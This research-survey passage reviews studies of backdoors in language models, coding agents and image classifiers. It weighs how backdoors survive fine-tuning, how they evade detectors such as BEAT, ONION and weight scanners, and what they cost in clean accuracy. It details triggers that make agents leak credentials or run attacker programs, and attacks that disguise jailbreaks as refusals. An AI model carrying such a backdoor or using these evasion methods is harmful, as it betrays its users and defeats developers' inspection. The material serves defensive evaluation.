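Whether a backdoor survives further training depends on how low its loss was initially and on whether the gradients of the backdoor loss (g_b) and the new training loss (g_c) point in similar directions. Suppose a model has two weights, g_b is (3, 4) and the learning rate η is 0.01. If g_c is (1, −2), then g_b · g_c = 3 − 8 = −5, and a training step raises the backdoor loss by 0.05. If g_c is (1, 2), the product is 11 and the step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.11, so the developer strengthens the backdoor without knowing that it exists.

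This gives two measures of a released model:

- Strength is −log(L(θ) + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite.
- Gradient compatibility is (g_b · g_c) / ‖g_b‖, which is −1 and 2.2 in the two examples.

Backdoors with the same attack success rate can differ in strength. The original backdoors all worked every time at release, but an attacker could still lower their loss. A very low loss usually means a small gradient g_b, so each early step of clean training does little damage to the backdoor.

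To test the two factors, the researchers made many variants of the 7-billion-parameter model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility usually survived better. The formula covers only one step of fine-tuning, while the developer takes 3,000. When compatibility is near zero, the formula predicts almost no change, so effects it leaves out must have caused most of the drop in the weak variants' success rate.

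Refinement improved both measures in all three models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor loss fell by a factor of about 30, and compatibility rose from −0.079 to +0.016. The 30-billion-parameter model had the largest gains in both measures, yet its refined backdoor survived only half as well as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model. The two measures help compare versions of one model but do not predict how well backdoors survive in different models.

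Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, had already used gradient alignment in an attack called P-Trojan. The attacker chooses the trigger itself so that the gradients of the backdoor and an ordinary task point in similar directions. In a test with film reviews, a standard trigger gave a cosine of 0.20 between the gradients, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. P-Trojan's trigger gave a cosine of 0.60, and the rate stayed at 100%. The two triggers may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that alignment caused the difference.

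Their theory also limits what alignment can achieve. If clean fine-tuning does not make the model worse at the ordinary task, and changes the weights by a total distance of at most Δ, then

new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2) · Δ² − v · Δ · G · cosine,

where β, v and G are positive constants. The last term protects the backdoor, but the Δ² term grows faster. The bound guarantees that the backdoor gets no weaker only if Δ is at most 2vG · cosine/β. Tripling the cosine triples the amount of retraining that the guarantee covers, and beyond that point the theory promises nothing.

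Cui and colleagues report that over 99% of the backdoor's effect persisted across several models and tasks. The advantage was smaller when Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to coding agents. After fine-tuning, 52% of triggered inputs still activated the backdoor, compared with 40% for the original backdoor and 80% for the refined one. Combining P-Trojan with refinement gave 100%. However, the computed trigger was a jumble of fragments in two languages, which a filter for improbable words would probably detect. Choosing a trigger for persistence can therefore make the inputs that contain it easier to detect.

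### Whether the persistent models work as well

According to Zhan and colleagues, refinement keeps performance on ordinary tasks "comparable", but the comparison is between two backdoored models. The table shows how many of 300 software faults each model fixed:

| Model | Clean, before any training | Original backdoor at release | Refined backdoor at release | Original after all training | Refined after all training |
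|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 33.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 5.3% |

The clean 30-billion-parameter model fixed 101 faults, while the released backdoored versions fixed 20 and 16. A developer who compared them with the original would be unlikely to choose either. The two smaller models improved, probably because the data used to plant the backdoor also included normal coding steps, which taught them how to work as agents.

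It is unclear how much of the largest model's 27-point loss comes from the backdoor, because the researchers did not put a clean model through the same training in either the main experiments or the appendices. If a clean 30-billion-parameter model also fell from near 34% to about 5% after training on these coding records, the training method would have caused the loss, not the backdoor. The equal results of the two 7-billion-parameter models are also imprecise, because with 300 tasks each, a true difference of 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

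The experiments include no detector either, but one check on the method is relevant to stealth. At release, the refined 7-billion-parameter model sent the credentials on 5% of inputs without the trigger. If each input carried that risk independently, a developer who tried 50 ordinary inputs would have a 92% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The false activations disappeared after the developer's training. A developer who tested the model before training it might therefore catch a backdoor that one who trained it immediately would miss.

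Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, included clean controls. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands, through fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, and the backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's program.

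After all the training, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. This measure favours the attacker because, if all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. With a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached only 10.5%.

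Clean models never produced the attacker's command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After reinforcement learning, they wrote exactly the right command for 11.5% of clean tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. In this case, a persistent backdoor had no visible effect on clean accuracy, even though the attacker could only poison data. The main experiments did not test whether a detector could identify the finished models as poisoned.

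The increase with size agrees with Sleeper Agents, but larger models may have learned the backdoor better before any further training. Hu and colleagues cannot easily separate how well the models learned the backdoor from how well it survived, because the models rarely ran the command until fine-tuning had taught them the format of an agent's work. Zhan and colleagues found no steady increase with size.

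### A trigger without suspicious words

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so a triggered prompt need not contain any unusual word. In one experiment, an attacker poisoned a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions when the input passed a length limit, and it did so every time on inputs a few words over. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so the surviving backdoor had almost no effect on clean accuracy.

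Wen and colleagues tried three defences on models with length triggers:

- ONION deletes improbable words. At its most aggressive setting it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5%, and only because deleting words made some inputs too short.
- BAIT searches for an output that the model is suspiciously ready to produce. It did not flag the backdoored models.
- STRIP lengthens the input by mixing in other texts, so it exposed the backdoor when the original was already fairly long but not when it was short.

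The researchers ran these tests on newly backdoored classifiers, not on the model whose backdoor had survived fine-tuning, so the 40% and the failed detections come from different models. The backdoor is also detectable in the model's features. A probe on the last layer of the backdoored model separated long inputs from short ones perfectly, while in a clean model the probe's area under the curve fell to 0.90 towards the last layer. The researchers point out that a defender who thought of testing for length could probably find the backdoor.

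### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images, partly because a defender can't adjust words gradually. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for models with downloadable weights. The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. For backdoors that write insecure code, whose output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

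A defender may also find useful clues about a trigger without finding the exact trigger. On an open reconstruction of a Sleeper Agents model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gave its highest ranks to phrases closely related to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. It compares the results with those for several clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify some of the same words. In two kinds of small model, the top-ranked word or fragment was part of the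 real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

An attacker who knows the test can defeat it. When Khilar trained models to score low on this measure, the test found none of their triggers, while attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the test examined, but stronger signals elsewhere hid it. Tests on weights also seem to work less well on large models. Khilar cites a detector whose area under the curve fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

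Other detectors check individual prompts, as Anthropic's probe does. *LoRAScan* (2026) covers adapters, which are small sets of weights that people share and add to a model to change its behaviour. Across a standard collection of attacks, including one modelled on Sleeper Agents, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of clean ones.

A defender who can detect a backdoor may still not know how to remove it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack still worked 97% of the time. In image models, a defender can often delete the outlying neurons that reveal a backdoor, but in these language models, detection and repair depend on different parts of the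 network.

### Persistence and detection on the same model

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) measures persistence and stealth in models that reason through internal features instead of written words. After 25 passes through 9,000 clean examples at standard learning rates, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. Only a higher learning rate combined with a penalty on large weights removed it completely. A simple probe trained on labelled examples separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly, and a method that did not know the trigger reached an area under the curve of 0.985. Two attempts to hide the backdoor from the probe failed. Like the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, this one is easy to detect from the model's internal features while someone is using it.

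The attack by Zhang and colleagues gives a different result. It makes a model comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger, but the answer begins in the same way as an ordinary refusal. The researchers wanted to reduce the contrast between the backdoor and the behaviour that safety training reinforces. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 98.6%, and it stayed above 96% after each of six standard defences. Planting the backdoor lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 48.3% to 47.2%. Stronger repairs did remove it:

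| Repair | Attack success rate | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| Safety training, 3 passes | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| Safety training, 5 passes | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| Safety training, 7 passes | 4.3% | 38.1% |
| Deleting 20% of the weights | 100.0% | 41.4% |
| Deleting 40% of the weights | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Deleting 50% of the weights | 0.9% | 21.8% |

Three passes of safety training lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and had almost no effect on the backdoor. Removing it lowered accuracy by about 9 points, too much for a defender who can accept a loss of only 5. Much of that loss may come from the repair method, since accuracy fell even when the backdoor remained. Training that mixed in more general material might therefore remove the backdoor with a smaller loss.

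The evidence for stealth comes from tests with one detector, BEAT, which attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the prompt contains a trigger, the model should stop refusing, which should change the start of its answer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEAT detects earlier attacks nearly perfectly. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, BEAT detected 98% of triggered prompts in the public Sleeper Agents model using one set of harmful requests, but none using another. It detected no triggered prompts in the new attack with either set.

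BEAT normally examines about the first ten words or word fragments of an answer, which the new attack makes look normal. When Zhang and colleagues extended this to twenty, BEAT still detected nothing and began to flag up to 17% of prompts in a clean model. They did not try a probe on the model's internal features, which might do better because the model must still represent the trigger somewhere to continue after the refusal.

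## Whether one attack can meet all three goals

The language-model backdoor by Zhang and colleagues survived six standard repairs, evaded the one detector they tried and barely lowered the model's test scores. Whether it meets all three goals depends on how many repairs and detectors an attack has to withstand. The claim that an attacker must always give something up therefore has a strong form, in which withstanding even a few requires a sacrifice, and a weak form, in which only withstanding many does.

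### Two forms of the impossibility claim

The claim that no attack can be persistent, stealthy and harmless to clean accuracy at the same time is stronger than the claim that no attack tested so far has been all three, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Many failed attacks support the weak claim, but only a proof could establish the strong one, because the next attack might succeed. Refuting the strong claim would also take a proof, because an attack would have to withstand every detector and every repair within the accuracy budget, and an experiment can try only a few. A single experiment could refute the weak claim if it ran every test on the same backdoored model, ran the detectors on some clean models too, and compared the backdoored model's clean accuracy with that of a matching clean model.

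Both claims need limits on what the defender can do. A defender with unlimited data and computing power can remove any backdoor by training a new model from scratch. If she can only submit inputs and fine-tune by gradient descent, the signature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues meets all three goals, so the strong claim is false. For tasks whose labels are nearly linear, the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can correct any sufficiently accurate model, so something close to the strong claim is true. No theorem settles the question for ordinary image classifiers and language models.

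A reasonable standard for the weak claim would require an attack to have:

- a success rate of at least 60% after every repair that lowers clean accuracy by no more than 2 points
- a detectability close to 0.5 for detectors that examine inputs, features and weights
- a loss of clean accuracy no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

These thresholds are partly arbitrary, and a poisoning attacker may fail where a supply-chain attacker succeeds.

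### Ten attacks and three kinds of footprint

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues published a study of stealth that bears directly on the weak claim. They used ten attacks to plant backdoors in an 18-layer network, with four sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten classes of larger pictures). They ran nine of the attacks with two amounts of poisoned data on each set. The tenth, DFBA, needs no poisoned data, so they ran it once per set. This gave 9 × 4 × 2 + 4 = 76 configurations.

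They measured each backdoor's footprint with ten metrics for the inputs, three for the features and three for the weights. Some of the input metrics add up the changes to the pixels, and others estimate how different the trigger makes a picture look to a person.

Two of the measures are new. The first deals with triggered images that form several clusters in the network's features, for example one of stickered stop signs and another of stickered yield signs. A measure that treats all triggered images as one group can miss how closely each cluster matches genuine images of the attacker's class. Tajalli and colleagues therefore calculate, for each original class,

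(spread of the genuine images + spread of the triggered images) / distance between their centres,

and average the results. If both spreads are 1 and the centres are 4 apart, the value is 0.5. If the centres are 1 apart, it is 2, which means more overlap and a smaller footprint. They calculate this on a two-dimensional map of the features, and the resulting ranking of attacks agrees only moderately with one based on the full features (the rank correlation is about 0.5 on two of the image sets and 0.84 on a third).

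The other new measure looks for channels that both react to the trigger and influence the model's answer. For each channel, it is

(reaction to the trigger in the backdoored model / reaction in a clean model) × Lipschitz bound.

Dividing by the clean model's response corrects for triggers large enough to disturb any network. But the researchers average the result over all channels in one layer, which can hide a backdoor that uses a single channel. On CIFAR-10, DFBA scores 10.2 and BadNets 16.2, although DFBA's largest trigger-activated change is about 100 times that of BadNets.

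To combine the measures, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the configurations on each image set and converted the ranks to a scale from 0, the smallest footprint, to 1, the largest. The table shows the averages for each attack:

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker's access | Inputs | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended picture | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
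| Adap-Patch | Several patches | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended picture | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Computed pattern | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Grond | Computed pattern | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
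| DFBA | Patch | Weights | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the inputs, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Grond is the most balanced attack and the only one below 0.5 in every column, but its input footprint is still near the 42nd percentile.

These percentiles only compare the attacks with one another. Adding ten crude attacks to the study would improve Grond's percentiles without making its trigger any fainter. The percentiles of 0.42 for the trigger and 0.19 for the traces in the weights therefore don't show whether a defender would notice either one.

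### Fainter triggers and larger traces in the weights

Tajalli and colleagues also tested whether an attack with a small footprint in the inputs, features or weights tends to have a small one in the others. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures give the same ordering of the configurations and −1 if they give opposite orderings. Within each image set, measures of the same kind of footprint had average correlations of 0.50 to 0.69. The average correlation was −0.09 between input and feature measures, −0.28 between input and weight measures, and 0.42 between feature and weight measures.

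A correlation of −0.28 is weak. Given two configurations, the one with the fainter trigger would have the larger footprint in the weights roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% if faintness and footprint were unrelated. The relationship is also uncertain. With all image sets pooled, the correlation was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. The researchers estimated this uncertainty by resampling whole attacks, because different versions of the same attack resemble one another.

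The averages in the table show a stronger pattern, with a rank correlation of about −0.75 between the input and weight columns across the ten attacks. Averaging several measures probably removes much of the noise in each. Ten attacks are a small sample, and their designers chose what to optimise, so the pattern may reflect those choices more than any limit on what is possible.

However, Xu and colleagues suggested a plausible mechanism when they introduced Grond. A network may need especially prominent internal features to react to a very small change in the image. Grond's position in the table fits this only partly. Its trigger is faint, but it imitates features the network already recognises, so it may not need prominent new ones.

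How much this trade-off matters depends on what the defender sees. A website moderator may see triggered pictures, so a conspicuous trigger could expose the attack. A company that inspects a downloaded model before using it has no triggered pictures. An attacker who only needs to pass that inspection can therefore accept a visible trigger in return for smaller traces in the weights.

### Checking that the quiet attacks work

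Failed backdoors can look stealthy, so Tajalli and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing the 15 of 76 configurations with attack success rates below 60%, and again after removing the 25 below 80%. BppAttack, Adap-Patch and Grond still had the smallest footprints in the same three places, and no attack had the smallest in all three. With the 60% limit, the pooled correlation between inputs and weights became more negative, falling to −0.32, so failed backdoors did not cause the negative correlation.

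The stricter limit left only one of Grond's eight configurations and one of Adap-Patch's. To check that these were not lucky runs, the researchers trained each attack 14 more times on CIFAR-10, using three target classes. All 15 Grond models, including the original, had success rates of at least 80%, as did 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch models. On two of the three feature measures, every Adap-Patch model had a smaller footprint than any of 28 models with four other attacks. The same was true of every Grond model on two of the three weight measures. The stealthiest results are therefore repeatable on CIFAR-10, but there is less evidence from the other image sets.

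Footprints can also vary with the strength of the backdoor. In five runs of WaNet that differed only in random seed, attack success ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two runs with weaker backdoors left smaller footprints. One model per attack is not enough for a close comparison, especially because the Lipschitz bound and the trigger-activated change typically varied by about 17% between runs.

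### Where the cost goes

Even when the researchers excluded failed attacks, every attack had a moderate or large footprint somewhere. One explanation is that an attacker who keeps clean accuracy high and reduces one kind of footprint pays in some other way: with a less reliable backdoor, a more visible trigger or a need for more access. The results on CIFAR-100, where the clean model had an accuracy of 73.3%, show several such patterns. These figures are for the larger amount of poison, and the last column gives each attack's largest footprint in the earlier table:

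| Attack | Change in clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Largest footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grond | +1.4 points | 58.7% | Inputs, 0.42 |
| Narcissus | −0.3 points | 70.9% | Inputs, 0.89 |
| BppAttack | −0.3 points | 99.9% | Weights, 0.70 |
| DFST | +0.3 points | 100% | Features, 0.87 |
| DFBA | −1.3 points | 100% | Features, 1.00 |
| WaNet | −6.5 points | 99.8% | Weights, 0.69 |

Changes of a few tenths of a point could be chance, but WaNet's loss is almost certainly real. A second WaNet model, trained with less poison, lost 6.7 points. Grond's gain is harder to interpret because the researchers trained both of its models, which reached 74.7%, with the original Grond code and the clean model with other software. If the Grond code trains better models, the comparison could hide a loss caused by the backdoor. A clean model trained with the same code would settle this.

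DFBA works every time and has a faint trigger by most input measures, but leaves very obvious traces in the weights. On CIFAR-100, its largest trigger-activated change is 413, while no other attack exceeds 21.

#### Attack strength

Tajalli and colleagues plotted attack success against footprint to see whether attacks with smaller footprints succeeded less often. For inputs, there was almost no trade-off, since BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest footprints and success rates close to 100%. For features and weights, the smallest footprints came with lower success rates. The smallest feature footprint came from an Adap-Patch model, whose attack succeeded only 41.6% of the time. The two smallest weight footprints came from Grond models, with success rates of 76.6% and 92.9%.

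This fits the idea that making a backdoor stealthier weakens it, but Grond's 58.7% on CIFAR-100 has another possible cause. Grond leaves all labels correct, so it can poison only images that already belong to the attacker's class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100. The researchers therefore poisoned 0.7% of the images instead of 5%. Having many classes does not by itself make Grond weak. With 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and the same limit on pixel changes as on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 94.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues also tested it on German road signs, with 43 classes, and it succeeded 95.4% of the time, although they allowed pixel changes twice as large.

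An attack that works reliably in one type of network can also fail in another. BppAttack had a success rate of 99.8% in the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, but 59.5% in VGG16 and 3.5% in a small Vision Transformer. WaNet fell to 22.1% in the transformer, while BadNets still reached 100%. A poisoning attacker who doesn't know which network a developer will train may therefore do better with a crude patch than with an almost invisible trigger. BppAttack and WaNet avoid this uncertainty because they require control of training, which lets the attacker choose the network.

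#### Trigger visibility

Narcissus seems to give up a faint trigger in return for smaller traces inside the model. It needs only poisoned data, and its footprints in the features and weights are smaller than those of most other attacks, but its input footprint is the largest. On CIFAR-10, it changes pixels by up to 6% of the brightness range in the training images and by up to 19% when the attacker uses the backdoor. The trigger can therefore be faint to a developer who inspects the training data but obvious to someone who sees the images altered later.

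Adap-Patch also uses a fainter trigger in training than when the attack is used. However, a visible trigger does not guarantee a small footprint elsewhere, since DFST changes its images a great deal and still leaves a larger footprint in the features than any other attack except DFBA.

#### Access

Supply-chain attacks, which need control of training or of the weights, are generally no more balanced than poisoning attacks, which need only data, so the extra access does not seem to improve stealth. The average of each attack's largest footprint in the first table is 0.74 for the five supply-chain attacks and 0.69 for the five poisoning attacks. Grond, a supply-chain attack, is the most balanced of all, but the other four do worse than Adap-Patch, a poisoning attack.

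Access to training or to the weights gives an attacker more options but does not guarantee a good result. Grond uses control of training to flatten the channels that reveal a backdoor, while DFBA uses control of the weights to work without any training data. Lukas and Kerschbaum's parameter-controlled backdoor also benefits from control of training.

The idea that improving an attack in one respect always weakens it in another is also hard to disprove. If an attack is stealthy, accurate and persistent, one can usually find something else it lacks, such as a natural-looking trigger or the ability to work in every network. The hypothesis is testable only if it names the possible weaknesses in advance. A poisoning attack with an invisible trigger, full success, unchanged accuracy and good results in all the tests would disprove the version considered here. None of the ten attacks comes close.

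### The strongest candidates

Choudhary and colleagues proved that a backdoor can hide under random noise in the weights. They also tested their attack, Sparse Backdoor, on three types of network and three sets of images, with ten runs for each of the nine combinations. On CIFAR-10, a Vision Transformer lost 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy, while an 18-layer network lost 8.5. Attack success, averaged over the runs, ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%.

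They tested three detectors on both backdoored models and clean models with similar noise. The totals over all nine combinations are:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

The first two detectors did no better than guessing. UNICORN flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as clean ones, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time if the models were independent. For an 18-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models and four of the clean ones. Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.12 across the three detectors and call this close to guessing, but UNICORN did better than that average. Its results do not contradict their proof, which describes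 what happens as layers become very wide.

Persistence also depended on the network. The defender in these tests fine-tuned only the final layers, the ones the attack changes, using a set of images about 1% the size of the training set. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time in the transformer, but only 40.3% in the 18-layer network. On house numbers, the rates were 63.6% and 3.1%. Only two of the nine combinations, both using the transformer, lost less than 2 points of accuracy when the backdoor was planted and kept a success rate above 60% after fine-tuning.

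Fine-tuning could also repair the accuracy without removing the backdoor. In a smaller network on CIFAR-10, planting the backdoor lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 74.1%. One pass of fine-tuning raised it to 79.1%, while attack success stayed above 99%. An attacker might hide the loss of accuracy by fine-tuning the model before releasing it, but the proof of undetectability would not automatically cover the retrained weights.

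Judging by reported results, the best candidate among poisoning attacks is the one in *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025). Its trigger uses patterns that help a clean model recognise the attacker's target class, and it is designed to evade tests of an image's pixels, its frequencies and the network's features. The attack succeeded 89.3% to 97.4% of the time on five image datasets. STRIP could not distinguish triggered images from clean ones, and a detector that looks for unusual frequencies caught at most 1.5% of the triggered images.

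The attack did less well against tests of the model's features. Activation Clustering, which checks whether the training images of one class form two groups inside the network, identified the attacker's class. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor on road signs but missed it on photographs of animals, where the attacker's class had an anomaly index of 1.73, below the threshold of 2 and close to the 1.65 of a clean class. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the features remains difficult for an attacker who cannot control training. This agrees with Lukas and Kerschbaum's finding that no poisoning attack they tested was both persistent and hard to detect.

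Among language models, P-Trojan is an example of persistence without complete stealth. Cui and colleagues trained a backdoored model to sort film reviews into two categories, then fine-tuned it to use five, and the backdoor still worked every time. They also tested BadActs, a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones, which they consider too many false alarms for practical use. That may be true for a busy service, but a company could still use the detector to select inputs for a closer check.

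The persistent jailbreak backdoor by Zhang and colleagues has less evidence against it. In another model, Gemma, it succeeded 95.7% of the time before repair and at least 95.2% after each standard defence. Two specialised repairs and further safety training cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in a Llama model to between 0% and 7.2%, so these repairs work on at least some backdoors.

The following table compares five of the strongest candidates. It uses Sparse Backdoor's best combination and one of the best results from Eggen and colleagues, so both attacks look more dependable than they are.

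| Attack and model | Access | Success before repair | Accuracy change | Repairs tested | Detectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grond, 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Training | 98.0% | −1.3 points | Nine methods left at least 80.1%; distillation untested | Five methods each flagged at most 5 of 20 models; no clean models tested |
| Sparse Backdoor, Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 99.6% | −0.2 points | Fine-tuning left over 99%; pruning and distillation untested | Three methods did about as well as chance; tests for outlying weights untested |
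| Hidden direction, Vision Transformer, blood cells | Weights | 89% | No visible change | Pruning, clipping and noise left at least 75%; distillation untested | Neural Cleanse missed it; tests for outlying weights untested |
| 3S-Attack, several networks | Data | 89.3% to 97.4% | Not reported | Fine-pruning failed; fine-tuning and distillation untested | Activation Clustering detected it; Neural Cleanse detected it on road signs |
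| Persistent jailbreak backdoor, Llama, 8 billion parameters | Training | 98.6% | −1.1 points | Six standard methods left over 96%; longer safety training removed it but cost 9.1 points | BEAT missed it; probes of internal features untested |

Grond has been tested against the most repairs, but the evidence for its stealth is weak because it lacks false-alarm rates. The model that Xu and colleagues repaired was also about 1.3 points less accurate than their clean model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Tajalli and colleagues, Grond matched clean accuracy but had a lower success rate, 92.9%. Sparse Backdoor has the best-controlled evidence for stealth, and it did well on all three goals in every CIFAR-10 test that Choudhary and colleagues ran on the transformer. If those tests were enough, Sparse Backdoor would refute the weak claim, but it does not yet meet the fuller standard because nobody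 has tried to remove it by pruning or distillation.

The backdoor accounts for about 81 points of the 99.6% success rate in the transformer, because the trigger already worked on 18.6% of images on average in a clean transformer, with very large differences between runs. As with the hidden-direction backdoor, a defender could probably remove this one by replacing the final layers, since the attack leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

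The table omits the most persistent agent backdoors because their designers did not test whether a detector could recognise the finished models. Combining the best results of different attacks would not fill such gaps, because showing that one attack survives repair and another evades detection does not show that a single attack can do both.

### Backdoors that are inactive during inspection

Some attackers avoid detection during inspection by planting a backdoor that does not work until the user changes the model. In *Mind Your Heart*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built image classifiers that behaved normally when a company received them, even on inputs with the trigger. The backdoor became active when the company converted the classifier into a multi-exit network, which saves time by classifying easy images at an intermediate layer. This happened even if the company used only clean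 data for the conversion. The backdoor affected these early answers, while the original model's final answer stayed normal. In tests on three types of network and four sets of images, several detection and repair methods failed on the original models.

*Mind Your Heart* depends on a fairly specialised conversion, but ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision encoder, a network that turns images into features for other tasks. The attacker suppresses the backdoor before releasing the encoder, and it activates when a user fine-tunes the whole model. According to the paper, earlier backdoors that survive fine-tuning often leave the released model visibly compromised. A company can guard against both attacks by inspecting the model again after its last change.

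Backdoors with deferred activation do not fit the definitions of persistence and stealth well. Their success rate can be near zero during inspection, as in a clean model, and then rise after fine-tuning, which is normally considered a repair.
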